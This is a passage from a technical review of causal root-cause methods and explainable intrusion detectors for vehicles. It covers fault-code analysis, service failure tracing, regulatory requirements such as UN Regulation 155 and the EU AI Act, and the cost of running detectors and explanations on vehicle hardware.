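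*SEQ2CAUSE* (Math, 2026) replaces the cut-off with a test based on description length. For each code, the software adds up the logarithm of $p/q$ over all sequences with the pattern. It accepts the code if the sum exceeds the description length of one more arrow, about 20.6 for this number of codes and patterns, plus an allowance for the networks' errors. T contributes 2.5 per sequence, so nine sequences cover the description length. The low-voltage code contributes 0.18, so without the allowance 113 sequences would be enough to accept it, even if the small rise in probability is only an error of the network. The allowance grows with the number of sequences to prevent this. On artificial data, leaving it out reduced precision, the share of selected arrows that were correct, from 82% to 4%.

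The table shows the results on 50,000 vehicle sequences. Precision is the share of selected codes that appear in the experts' rule, and recall is the share of the rule's codes that the method found. TF-IDF, a formula from text search, ranks codes higher if they occur often with a pattern and rarely with others.

| Method | Evidence for each answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | One sequence | 55% | 31% |
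| seq2cause | One sequence | 58% | 36% |
| TF-IDF | Many sequences | 41% | 19% |
| CARGO | Many sequences | 61% | 46% |
| seq2cause | Many sequences | 69% | 48% |

Combining sequences helps, but even the best method misses half the codes. Five established algorithms produced no result within three days, whereas OSCAR took 12 minutes. When Math reduced the problem to the 500 most frequent codes and 500 sequences, the established algorithms finished but found no correct causes, because any given code and pattern occurred together too rarely for a statistical test.

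These comparisons leave out decision trees, an obvious competitor. An error pattern is a Boolean function of which codes are present, and decision trees are good at learning such functions. Training a tree for each pattern would show whether the sequence networks are needed to recover the rules.

### What "cause" means for an error pattern

The experts' rules both define the patterns and serve as the ground truth for the tests, so a method scores well if it reconstructs the rule, whether or not the rule identifies the defective part. T indicates that the valve has stuck but doesn't cause it to stick, and the rule uses T to define a pattern.

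Part of the low recall may also come from the ground truth used for scoring. A car can match the eight-code rule with only four of its codes, so if all eight count as correct answers, a perfect test on that car would find only half of them. Math and colleagues also estimate that about 12% of the rules are missing.

The networks also cause some of the errors. OSCAR's accuracy dropped sharply for rare patterns, because EPredictor has too few examples to estimate their probabilities. Engineers often need the most help with rare defects. Better predictions also don't guarantee that OSCAR will identify causes more accurately. OSCAR begins testing after the first 15 codes. When Math and colleagues raised this to 30, EPredictor's F1 score rose from 90.6% to 92.6%, but the F1 score for the causes fell from 40% to 27%, partly because the test can't select the codes it skips as causes.

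Reading the results causally requires three assumptions, one of which is that no unrecorded factor influences both a code and the pattern. This is plausible for error patterns, because the rule uses only codes. It is much less plausible for the arrows that seq2cause also draws between codes, because most physical defects are not in the data. For example, a corroded connector shared by the pedal and throttle sensors could trigger P and then T. P would help predict T, so the software would draw an arrow from P to T, although neither code causes the other.

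Math tested the effect of missing data by deleting random events from artificial sequences. The method coped with losses of up to about 20%, but random gaps are a milder problem than a defect that never appears in any sequence.

The methods also assume that the recorded order is the causal order. A control unit stores a code when a self-check fails, which may be long after the defect began. If the throttle check runs every few milliseconds and the pedal check only once a minute, the throttle code T can be recorded first even when the pedal caused the trouble. Because the methods only draw arrows forward in time, they could not then draw the correct arrow from the pedal code to T.

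The third assumption is that the networks estimate the probabilities well. Math proves that the error in the gain stays below a bound that shrinks as the network improves, and that the arrows are correct if the bound serves as the threshold and true causes clearly exceed it. In Math's own example of a typical event, the bound is 0.053. The tests on artificial sequences of 1,000 event types used a threshold of 0.00003, so the proof doesn't cover them. The method still achieved an F1 score of 91% in these tests, against 69% for the best competing method.

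seq2cause can use the arrows between codes to name a root cause, which Math defines as the earliest code from which arrows lead to the pattern's direct causes. Math shows one vehicle in which early sensor failures precede mechanical faults and then a battery problem. The vehicle data contain no verified arrows between codes, so the accuracy of these root causes is unknown. Repair records would be a better check than the experts' rules, because they show which part the workshop replaced and whether the codes came back.

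### Turning causes into rules

A list of codes doesn't show how the codes combine into a rule. If T and U both make a pattern more likely, the rule could be "T and U" or "T or U". *Multi-Agent Causal Reasoning System for Error Pattern Rule Automation in Vehicles* (Math, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to get from the codes to a rule. Its system, CAREP, has one component that finds codes related to a pattern, another that collects the codes' descriptions and other background information, and a third that combines this material into candidate Boolean rules and writes out its reasoning.

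*Neuro-Symbolic Rule Discovery*, a workshop paper on the same system, explains that the causal step comes first because language models on their own tend to choose codes whose descriptions sound related to the defect, whether or not the rule needs them. CAREP therefore gives the language model one list of codes that make the pattern more likely and another of codes that make it less likely. In the throttle example, T would be in the first list and P in the second, which suggests the rule "T and not P".

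Math, Lorenz and colleagues report that CAREP recovers unknown rules on the BMW data better than language models without the causal lists. A candidate rule is also easier to check than a list of information gains, because an engineer can run it on recorded sequences and count how often it disagrees with the experts' patterns. The written reasoning is less reliable evidence, since a language model can give a convincing reason for a wrong rule.

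### Following a failure from service to service

Fault codes describe the control unit that stored them. Some newer functions, such as automated valet parking, depend on programs called services that also run on servers outside the car. A failure in one service often shows up in another. Researchers at the University of Stuttgart developed SDVDiag to trace such failures to their origin.

The 2025 version of *SDVDiag* builds two graphs. The first, a dependency graph, shows which services communicate. The software derives it from traces, which are records of the requests between services. The second graph shows causal links between metrics such as processor load and memory use, as estimated by a neural network. The software attaches each metric to its service and deletes causal links between services that aren't connected in the dependency graph. During an incident, it copies the current graph,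 marks recent anomalies, and removes paths through services that have no anomalies.

A random walk then ranks the possible causes. It starts at the anomaly and repeatedly moves to a neighbouring metric, following stronger links with higher probability. The most visited metrics rank highest. Suppose the valet parking service uses too much memory, and its links lead to a control service with probability 0.8 and to a login service with probability 0.2. The control service links to a map service. If each walk has ten steps and stays at any service with no further links, 1,000 walks visit the map service about 7,200 times, the login service 2,000 times and the control service 800 times.

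The map service ranks first because it is at the end of the strongest path, regardless of how abnormal its own readings are. If only the control service had failed, the ranking would be the same, unless the software had already removed the map service because it had no anomalies. In the throttle example, a walk on the graph from the engine speed ends at the pedal. It would stop at the throttle only if the software found an anomaly in the throttle and none in the pedal. A detector that examines each signal separately finds neither the throttle reading nor the pedal reading unusual.

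The researchers tested this version on a charging application for small robot vehicles by simulating high processor load in one charging service. Load then fell in other charging services on the same server and rose on other servers, which took over the requests. Load also rose in the vehicles' own services, which had to calculate the nearest charging station themselves. SDVDiag identified the correct service despite the dense links between these changes, but the test included only this one fault.

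### Correcting the graph with expert answers

Many causal links learned from metrics alone are false. The April 2026 version of *SDVDiag* therefore shows experts two candidate causes for a given metric and asks which is more likely. A network trained on their answers scores the links, and the software chooses further questions where it is least certain. Judging pairs takes much less work than judging every possible link.

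After this step, the software removes low-confidence links and links between services that, according to the traces, never communicated. If several links connect the same two services, it keeps only the strongest. The researchers tested the process on an automated valet parking application with seven services. They compared the output of each stage with a graph of 19 links that experts drew.

| Stage | Links | Precision | Recall |
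|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from metrics | 137 | 14% | 100% |
| After 30 expert answers | 49 | 32% | 84% |
| After the check against traces | 16 | 100% | 84% |

The expert answers removed 88 links, three of which were correct. The researchers say the missing links mostly concern services that were rarely called during the test. This would explain a loss during the trace check, but the table shows recall had already fallen before that check.

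The 100% precision is less impressive than it looks because the ground truth isn't independent of the method. Experts drew the ground-truth graph from their knowledge of the architecture and of which services communicate. Experts also answered the questions, and the traces record the same communication. The test therefore shows that the process can reproduce the experts' view of the system, and the researchers acknowledge that this view is an estimate.

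The trace check also assumes that services influence each other only through requests. But two services on the same server can slow each other down without exchanging a message, as the charging test showed. If they never call each other, the check would delete a correct link between them.

Other causes don't appear in the metrics. In the valet parking test, too many requests overflowed a queue, and a vehicle stopped at the drop-off point although parking spaces were free. The queue had no metrics of its own, so the experts added a rule that inserts a queue into the graph as a cause of the valet parking service's processor load when that load exceeds 80%. The random walk then identified the queue as the root cause. The rule helped only because the experts already knew about the queue, and with it the method would also attribute any other overload to the queue.

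### Adding logs and starting automatically

The June 2026 version of *SDVDiag* adds the services' log messages to the metrics. Logs can record what went wrong, for example a failed memory allocation, when the metrics show only rising memory use. The software replaces variable parts such as addresses with placeholders and merges consecutive repeats of a message, which shortened the logs by 61%. One network summarises the logs of each service and another combines the summary with the metrics. The software links two metrics if their combined representations are similar.

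Across ten recordings, this produced 134 links on average, compared with 182 from metrics alone. The researchers scored each graph against expert estimates. A correct link adds its confidence to the score, a reversed link subtracts it, and a missing link subtracts one point. Extra links carry no direct penalty, because they might be real relations that the experts missed, but the researchers divide the total by the number of links. The last two columns of the table undo this division.

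| Expert answers | Links, metrics only | Links, with logs | Score, metrics only | Score, with logs | Total, metrics only | Total, with logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 182 | 134 | 0.016 | 0.057 | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| 15 | 182 | 112 | 0.081 | 0.096 | 14.7 | 10.8 |
| 30 | 134 | 75 | 0.059 | 0.133 | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| 45 | 104 | 60 | 0.105 | 0.335 | 10.9 | 20.1 |
| 60 | 92 | 56 | 0.271 | 0.651 | 24.9 | 36.5 |

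After 60 answers, the graph built with logs scores 2.4 times as high as the graph built from metrics alone, but its total is only 1.5 times as high. The rest of its advantage comes from having fewer links. After 15 answers, the graph from metrics alone has the higher total. Logs probably improve the graph, but the 2.4-fold difference in score overstates the improvement.

In this version, the random walk starts at the service with the highest anomaly score, so an engineer no longer has to choose a suspicious one. The software continually rebuilds the graph from the last 10 to 15 minutes of data, because software updates and changing traffic soon make an old graph wrong. However, the network that processes the metrics was trained on graphs from standard discovery algorithms, so it may have inherited their errors.

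Similarity has no direction, so the traces determine the direction of the arrows, which point from the service that makes a request to the one that answers it. In the test, the researchers put an oversized map into the map service. The control service, which regularly fetches the map, needed more processor time and memory to load it and answered the valet parking service late. Unfinished requests then piled up and filled the valet parking service's memory, which set off the alarm. The walk followed the requests from valet parking to control to map and ranked the map service's memory use highest. With metrics alone, the link between control and map was too weak for the walk to follow.

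Following requests leads to the origin of the fault here because a bad answer harms the service that asked for it. An overload spreads the other way, since a service that sends too many requests slows down the service answering them. Following requests would then lead away from the origin.

An injected fault is better ground truth than an expert's graph because its origin is certain, but the June test contains only one. A random choice among the six services that did not raise the alarm would also be right one time in six, so the researchers have good reason to call for tests with many kinds of fault.

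## What engineers, investigators and regulators can use

A ranking of possible root causes, like the one SDVDiag produces, suits people who can open the system and check each one. Others who handle vehicle alarms need different information, and some never look at individual alarms.

### Four people and the throttle alarm

A test engineer needs to know where the fault began. The engineer can usually repeat the drive, so the answer need not be final. A short list of places to check, the time each signal first left its expected range, and a recording of the same drive without the fault are enough. For the throttle alarm, the list would contain the valve, the throttle command and the pedal signal. The engineer could probably find where the fault began within minutes by comparing the commanded throttle position with the actual one and reading the pedal's second sensor track. A list of each signal's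 share of the anomaly score would often lead the engineer only to the pedal.

A security analyst may receive alarms from thousands of cars, and needs to know which inputs raised each score, in the same format for every car, so that software can group similar alarms. The volume makes grouping essential. X-CANIDS computes 200 scores per second, and its threshold lies at the 99.3rd percentile of a normal drive, so about 5,000 windows in an hour of harmless driving would exceed it. X-SPUR's false alarm rate of 0.81% would mean 16 false alarms every second on its test network, which produced about 1,973 windows per second. Two video streams caused most of the false alarms in the test by Kim and Jeong, so an analyst who sorts by stream and field could examine a few cases instead of thousands. A large group of false alarms also gives the analyst a clue about the pattern the detector has learned.

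An accident investigator can't repeat the event but needs to know where the disturbance began and in what order things happened. The alarm is only one piece of evidence, and recorded data that can confirm or rule out each explanation helps most. Ordinary crash recorders may not be enough. The US rules for them require the throttle opening or the accelerator pedal position, so a recorder can comply by storing only one, and the mismatch in the throttle example would then be invisible. The order of events is also less certain than it appears in a log. Jeong and colleagues explain that a CAN message carries no transmission time, and each receiver adds a timestamp from its own clock. Logs from two control units may therefore differ on whether the pedal or the throttle moved first.

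An approval authority decides whether a type of vehicle may go on sale, and mainly needs to know whether the protective measures work. For a learned detector, it needs to know what pattern the detector has learned and which attacks it misses. Test reports show this better than explanations of single alarms, especially if the tests include attacks that differ from the training data. A surrogate tree or an average attribution may reveal a shortcut the detector has learned, which could help the authority decide which attacks to ask about.

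### UN Regulation 155

Researchers often justify explainable detectors by pointing to UN Regulation 155, the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. Jeong and colleagues, for instance, write that it obliges carmakers to install intrusion detection systems in their vehicles, and that such a system should provide information for analysing attacks. They cite paragraph 7.3.5. In the current text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the relevant paragraph is 7.3.7, and it requires measures for each vehicle type that

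- detect and prevent cyber-attacks against vehicles of that type,
- support the manufacturer in monitoring threats, vulnerabilities and attacks, and
- provide "data forensic capability", so that someone can analyse attempted or successful attacks.

None of these points mentions an explanation, and the requirements in paragraphs 7.2 to 7.4 don't mention intrusion detection systems either. An annex comes closer to Jeong and colleagues' reading, because it lists detecting malicious internal messages, such as those on a CAN bus, as a measure to consider. But the carmaker chooses the method, and either a timing rule or a neural network could qualify if the carmaker can show that it works.

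The forensic requirement is for data, which an explanation can't replace. Suppose one carmaker's detector outputs only "attack" but keeps the messages from before and after each alarm, while another's names the most suspicious signal but discards the messages. The first carmaker is closer to meeting the requirement because an analyst can still reconstruct the attack and run any explanation method later, whereas the second has only a signal name that nobody can check.

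Other paragraphs apply to the carmaker's organisation, which must monitor continually and include cars already on the road. It must be able to detect and analyse attacks from vehicle data and logs while respecting the privacy of owners and drivers, particularly their consent. At least once a year, it must report its monitoring results to the authority and confirm that its protective measures are still effective. If the reporting or the response is insufficient, the authority may withdraw the certificate for the carmaker's management system.

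Explanations are not compulsory, but they can help with compliance. An analyst who knows which field raised the score can write a better report, and a developer who finds that the detector relies on a shortcut can repair a measure that would otherwise fail.

The UK authority audits manufacturers by reviewing their management systems and interviewing the people involved, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Much therefore depends on what the assessors ask. An assessor could well ask why a detector raises alarms, and a carmaker with no answer would be in a weak position. The rules may also change. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulations, reports that a group at a UN working party's September 2026 session was reviewing proposed amendments for vehicles built in stages by several manufacturers, though these don't concern how detectors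 give reasons.

Regulation 155 also covers only attacks. It does not apply if the throttle valve sticks because of carbon deposits, although the detector and the three readings may be the same as in an attack.

### The standards

A footnote in Regulation 155 lists several standards as examples of the risk assessment knowledge that approval staff should have. The footnote doesn't make them binding, but carmakers commonly follow them to show that their work is careful.

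ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers cybersecurity engineering over a vehicle's whole life, including monitoring, evaluating security events and responding to incidents. It sets out processes but explicitly doesn't prescribe specific technology, so it doesn't require an explainable detector. Analysts evaluating an event still need to judge whether an alarm matters, and an explanation can help.

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, including a stuck or wrongly commanded throttle. Safety mechanisms under the standard must detect a fault and bring the car into a safe state before the fault can cause harm. Limiting engine power is a sensible response to both a stuck valve and a false pedal signal, so the safety mechanism may not need to tell them apart, although a mechanic does. The 2018 edition has no special requirements for machine learning.

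ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) fills part of that gap by covering the safety of AI in road vehicles. It addresses explainability more directly than the other two documents, treating it as one of several properties that can support a safety argument. Developers decide which properties their system needs, so a detector can comply without explaining each alarm if other evidence supports its safety.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

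The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep logs and make the systems transparent enough for users to interpret their output. These duties don't apply directly to type-approved vehicles. If they did, they would be the strongest legal argument for explainable detectors.

This follows from how the Act treats products that already have their own safety laws. Section B of the Act's *Annex I* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the EU's general regulation on vehicle approval (2018/858) and its regulation on vehicle safety (2019/2144). In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the paragraph on Section B products. The only articles that apply to high-risk AI in these products are Article 6(1) (which classifies the system as high-risk), the new Article 60a,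 and Articles 102 to 112. The articles on logging and transparency do not apply. The original 2024 Act already contained a very similar exemption, so the amendment didn't take cars out of the Act.

The duties can still affect cars indirectly. The European Commission's *Article 109* requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed vehicle safety rules for AI systems that are safety components. *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, contains the same rule for the regulation on vehicle approval. This wording leaves room for adaptation, so a future rule could require interpretable alarms, detailed logs or neither.

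Accounts of the law written for the industry don't always make this distinction. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, from the European intelligent transport partnership ERTICO, gives 2 August 2028 as the date when high-risk obligations take effect for vehicle safety components. This conflicts with the exemption, at least for type-approved cars. A carmaker relying on this account would prepare for duties that the Act itself doesn't impose on it, but someone who knew only about the exemption might overlook the rules that the Commission can still write.

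A detector might not be a safety component. Under the amended definition, a component counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A detector that closes the throttle when the driver releases the pedal would very likely count, but one that only stores messages for the workshop probably wouldn't, since the car drives as safely without it.

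These rules therefore require working measures, usable data and people who can analyse an attack. Contrary to a common claim, their text does not require explainable detectors. A carmaker could comply with an opaque detector and good logs, though its analysts would have a harder job.

### What an explanation costs on the vehicle

Splitting the score among the signals takes almost no extra computation, because the detector has already calculated the parts. Most of the computation goes into running the detector. Jeong and colleagues measured the speed of X-CANIDS on the Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for vehicles and robots. The software has to process 200 windows per second. It processed only 115 per second in batches of four and 239 in batches of eight, so they chose eight.

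The detector processes windows in groups of eight, so the first window waits up to 35 milliseconds for the other seven. Preparing the data takes another 4.8 milliseconds and running the network on the group takes 33.5, for a total of 38 to 73 milliseconds. Many messages in the car repeat every 10 milliseconds, so several forged ones can arrive before the alarm. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the detector is too slow to trigger an automatic countermeasure. It also occupies one and a half of the board's eight processor cores, about 2.7 GB of memory and 63% of the graphics processor.

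These figures leave out the time the detector needs to collect enough forged samples to cross its threshold. It averages each signal's error over 150 samples, or 0.75 seconds, so the first forged samples change the average only slightly. If a forged signal would reach a ratio of 1,000 after filling the whole window, it would cross the threshold of 28.2 after five samples, or 25 milliseconds. If the ratio for a full window is only 100, the detector needs 43 samples, or 215 milliseconds, before processing begins. Subtle attacks therefore take longer to detect than the measured latency suggests.

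X-SPUR has 98.5 million parameters, compared with 289,000 for AERO, its closest competitor. Kim and Jeong tested it on a newer board, the Jetson AGX Orin, where it processed 228 windows per second, about a ninth of the rate at which the test network produces them. They then shortened the input from 256 to 192 tokens and evaluated only one window for every 12 packets, which brought the load below the board's capacity. The AUC fell to 0.9962, slightly below AERO's.

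The smaller setting also weakens the explanations, a loss that the AUC doesn't measure. With one ten-packet window for every 12 packets, two of the 12 are never evaluated. The software carries the last score forward for the skipped windows, but it has no surprisals for the fields of those two packets. If one of them is the forged packet, the analyst gets a list of fields from neighbouring packets instead. The shorter input can also cut off the end of a long window, and no overlapping window covers the missing part.

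Explanation methods that treat the detector as a black box multiply these running times. The table shows how long each board would take to complete the 200,000 runs in the KernelSHAP example if it did nothing else.

| Detector | Windows per second needed | Windows per second measured | Time for 200,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-CANIDS, groups of 8 | 200 | 239 | 14 minutes |
| X-SPUR, full | 1,973 | 228 | 15 minutes |
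| X-SPUR, reduced | 164 | 299 | 11 minutes |

X-CANIDS can process about 2,010 windows per second in batches of 1,024, which would cut the time to 100 seconds. That is fast enough for a workshop but too slow for a decision while driving. Integrated gradients would take roughly a second on the same hardware because they need only a few dozen forward and backward passes.

X-SPUR's alarms are also slow because its smoothing uses up to 31 later windows from the same stream, and the software has to wait for them regardless of the processor. The median wait was 466 milliseconds on the main dataset, and for one window in twenty it was 959 milliseconds or more. On the CarDS recordings, where packets follow each other faster, the median was 10.7 milliseconds. Kim and Jeong suggest smoothing over past windows only, which would remove the wait, but they haven't tested it.

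### Explaining the alarm after the drive

Few of these delays matter if the car only detects the anomaly and a server or workshop computer explains it later. A server can also run several explanation methods on the same alarm and compare the results. This requires storing everything that went into the alarm, which is more than one might expect.

For X-CANIDS, the smallest useful record is the 107 ratios, which take up about 430 bytes. They are enough to reproduce the ranking but not to test it, because replacing a signal with a normal value requires the original window. Saving the window would allow that test, but it still shows a silenced message's last payload, so an analyst with only the window could miss that the messages had stopped.

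The raw messages are the better record, and they don't take up much space. A CAN bus running at 500 kilobits per second, a common speed, carries at most 3.75 MB per minute, not counting timestamps. A control unit could keep the last minute in memory and save it when an alarm goes off, along with the minute that follows. For the throttle alarm, the messages from just before the alarm would show whether the throttle opened while the pedal stayed at 0, or whether both were at 3 and the pedal reading then dropped, which would suggest a false pedal signal. The log should also include the commanded throttle position, the second pedal track and any stored fault codes, even if the detector doesn't use them.

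Reproducing the alarm itself requires more than the window that triggered it. One X-SPUR score depends on 63 overlapping windows, which together span 72 packets of the same stream. An archive with only the ten packets of the flagged window would often yield a different score, and could even show no alarm. The archive also needs

- the exact version of the detector, including its weights, thresholds and normal error levels
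- the CAN database that turned the payloads into signals
- the baseline or background data, for attribution methods
- the random seed, for methods that draw samples.

The baseline can change the ranking, but it is easy to forget. The software version matters because an update may replace the detector between the accident and the investigation. An investigator who runs the new version on the old data could end up explaining an alarm that the car never raised.

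Recording more data also intrudes more on the driver's privacy, since speed and pedal positions reveal how a person drives. Saving data only around alarms limits this intrusion if false alarms are rare, but a detector that raises thousands of them per hour would record nearly the whole journey.

### Reports written by language models

Few mechanics can interpret a list of 107 ratios. A language model could turn the numbers into a paragraph, but it might add a cause that isn't in them.

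The Shapley values for the throttle alarm depend on the baseline. With a baseline of 3, the pedal ranks first, and a model given these values might write that the pedal sensor has failed. With a baseline of 0, the throttle ranks first, and the model might write that the valve has stuck open. Both reports would read well, but they would contradict each other. The values from the first baseline support only a sentence such as "Compared with a driver pressing the pedal to 3, the pedal reading accounts for 9 of the 9.25 points."

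A language model can also improve on the numbers, as it did on the test bench of Abboush and colleagues, where its prompt contained knowledge about how faults spread. The resulting text is a useful diagnosis, but it no longer explains the detector's score, and readers need to be able to tell a diagnosis from an explanation. A report could separate them by listing the measured values, then the attribution with its baseline, and then possible causes, each with the check that would confirm it. A template can fill in the first two parts without adding anything, so they don't need a language model.

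Developers can test whether a written report depends on the attribution. They could swap the pedal's and the throttle's attributions and generate the report again. If it still identifies the valve as the cause, the model is relying on what usually goes wrong in cars. They could also replace the signal names with letters. A model that used only the numbers would give the same ranking, while one that relied on the names could no longer give the same explanation. Grading reports by how convincing they sound would miss both problems.

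### Do explanations help the people who use them?

No published study seems to have measured whether explanations help people handle vehicle alarms faster or more accurately. Jeong and colleagues expect theirs to help incident response teams, and Kim and Jeong expect field-level surprisal to support analysts, but their evidence consists of attacks in which the highlighted signals or fields make sense to an expert. This shows that the output is readable, but not whether an analyst would have reached the same conclusion from a plot of the raw signals.

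The nearest evidence comes from ordinary computer networks, where plain-language explanations helped people understand a decision tree's boundaries. Finding a faulty part takes more than understanding a boundary. Results from other fields also give reason for caution. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's answer, whether or not it was right. A mechanic might similarly trust a ranking more because it comes with numbers, and replace a healthy pedal sensor.

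An experiment with mechanics would not be hard to design. Half the cars could have a stuck throttle valve and half a false pedal signal, with both faults producing the same three readings at the alarm. One group of mechanics would get only the alarm, another the recorded signals, and a third the signals and an attribution. The researchers would measure the time to the right repair and count the healthy parts replaced. They would do this separately for each fault, because an attribution that always ranks the pedal first would speed up work on the cars with the false pedal signal and slow it down on the others, and the average might show no effect.
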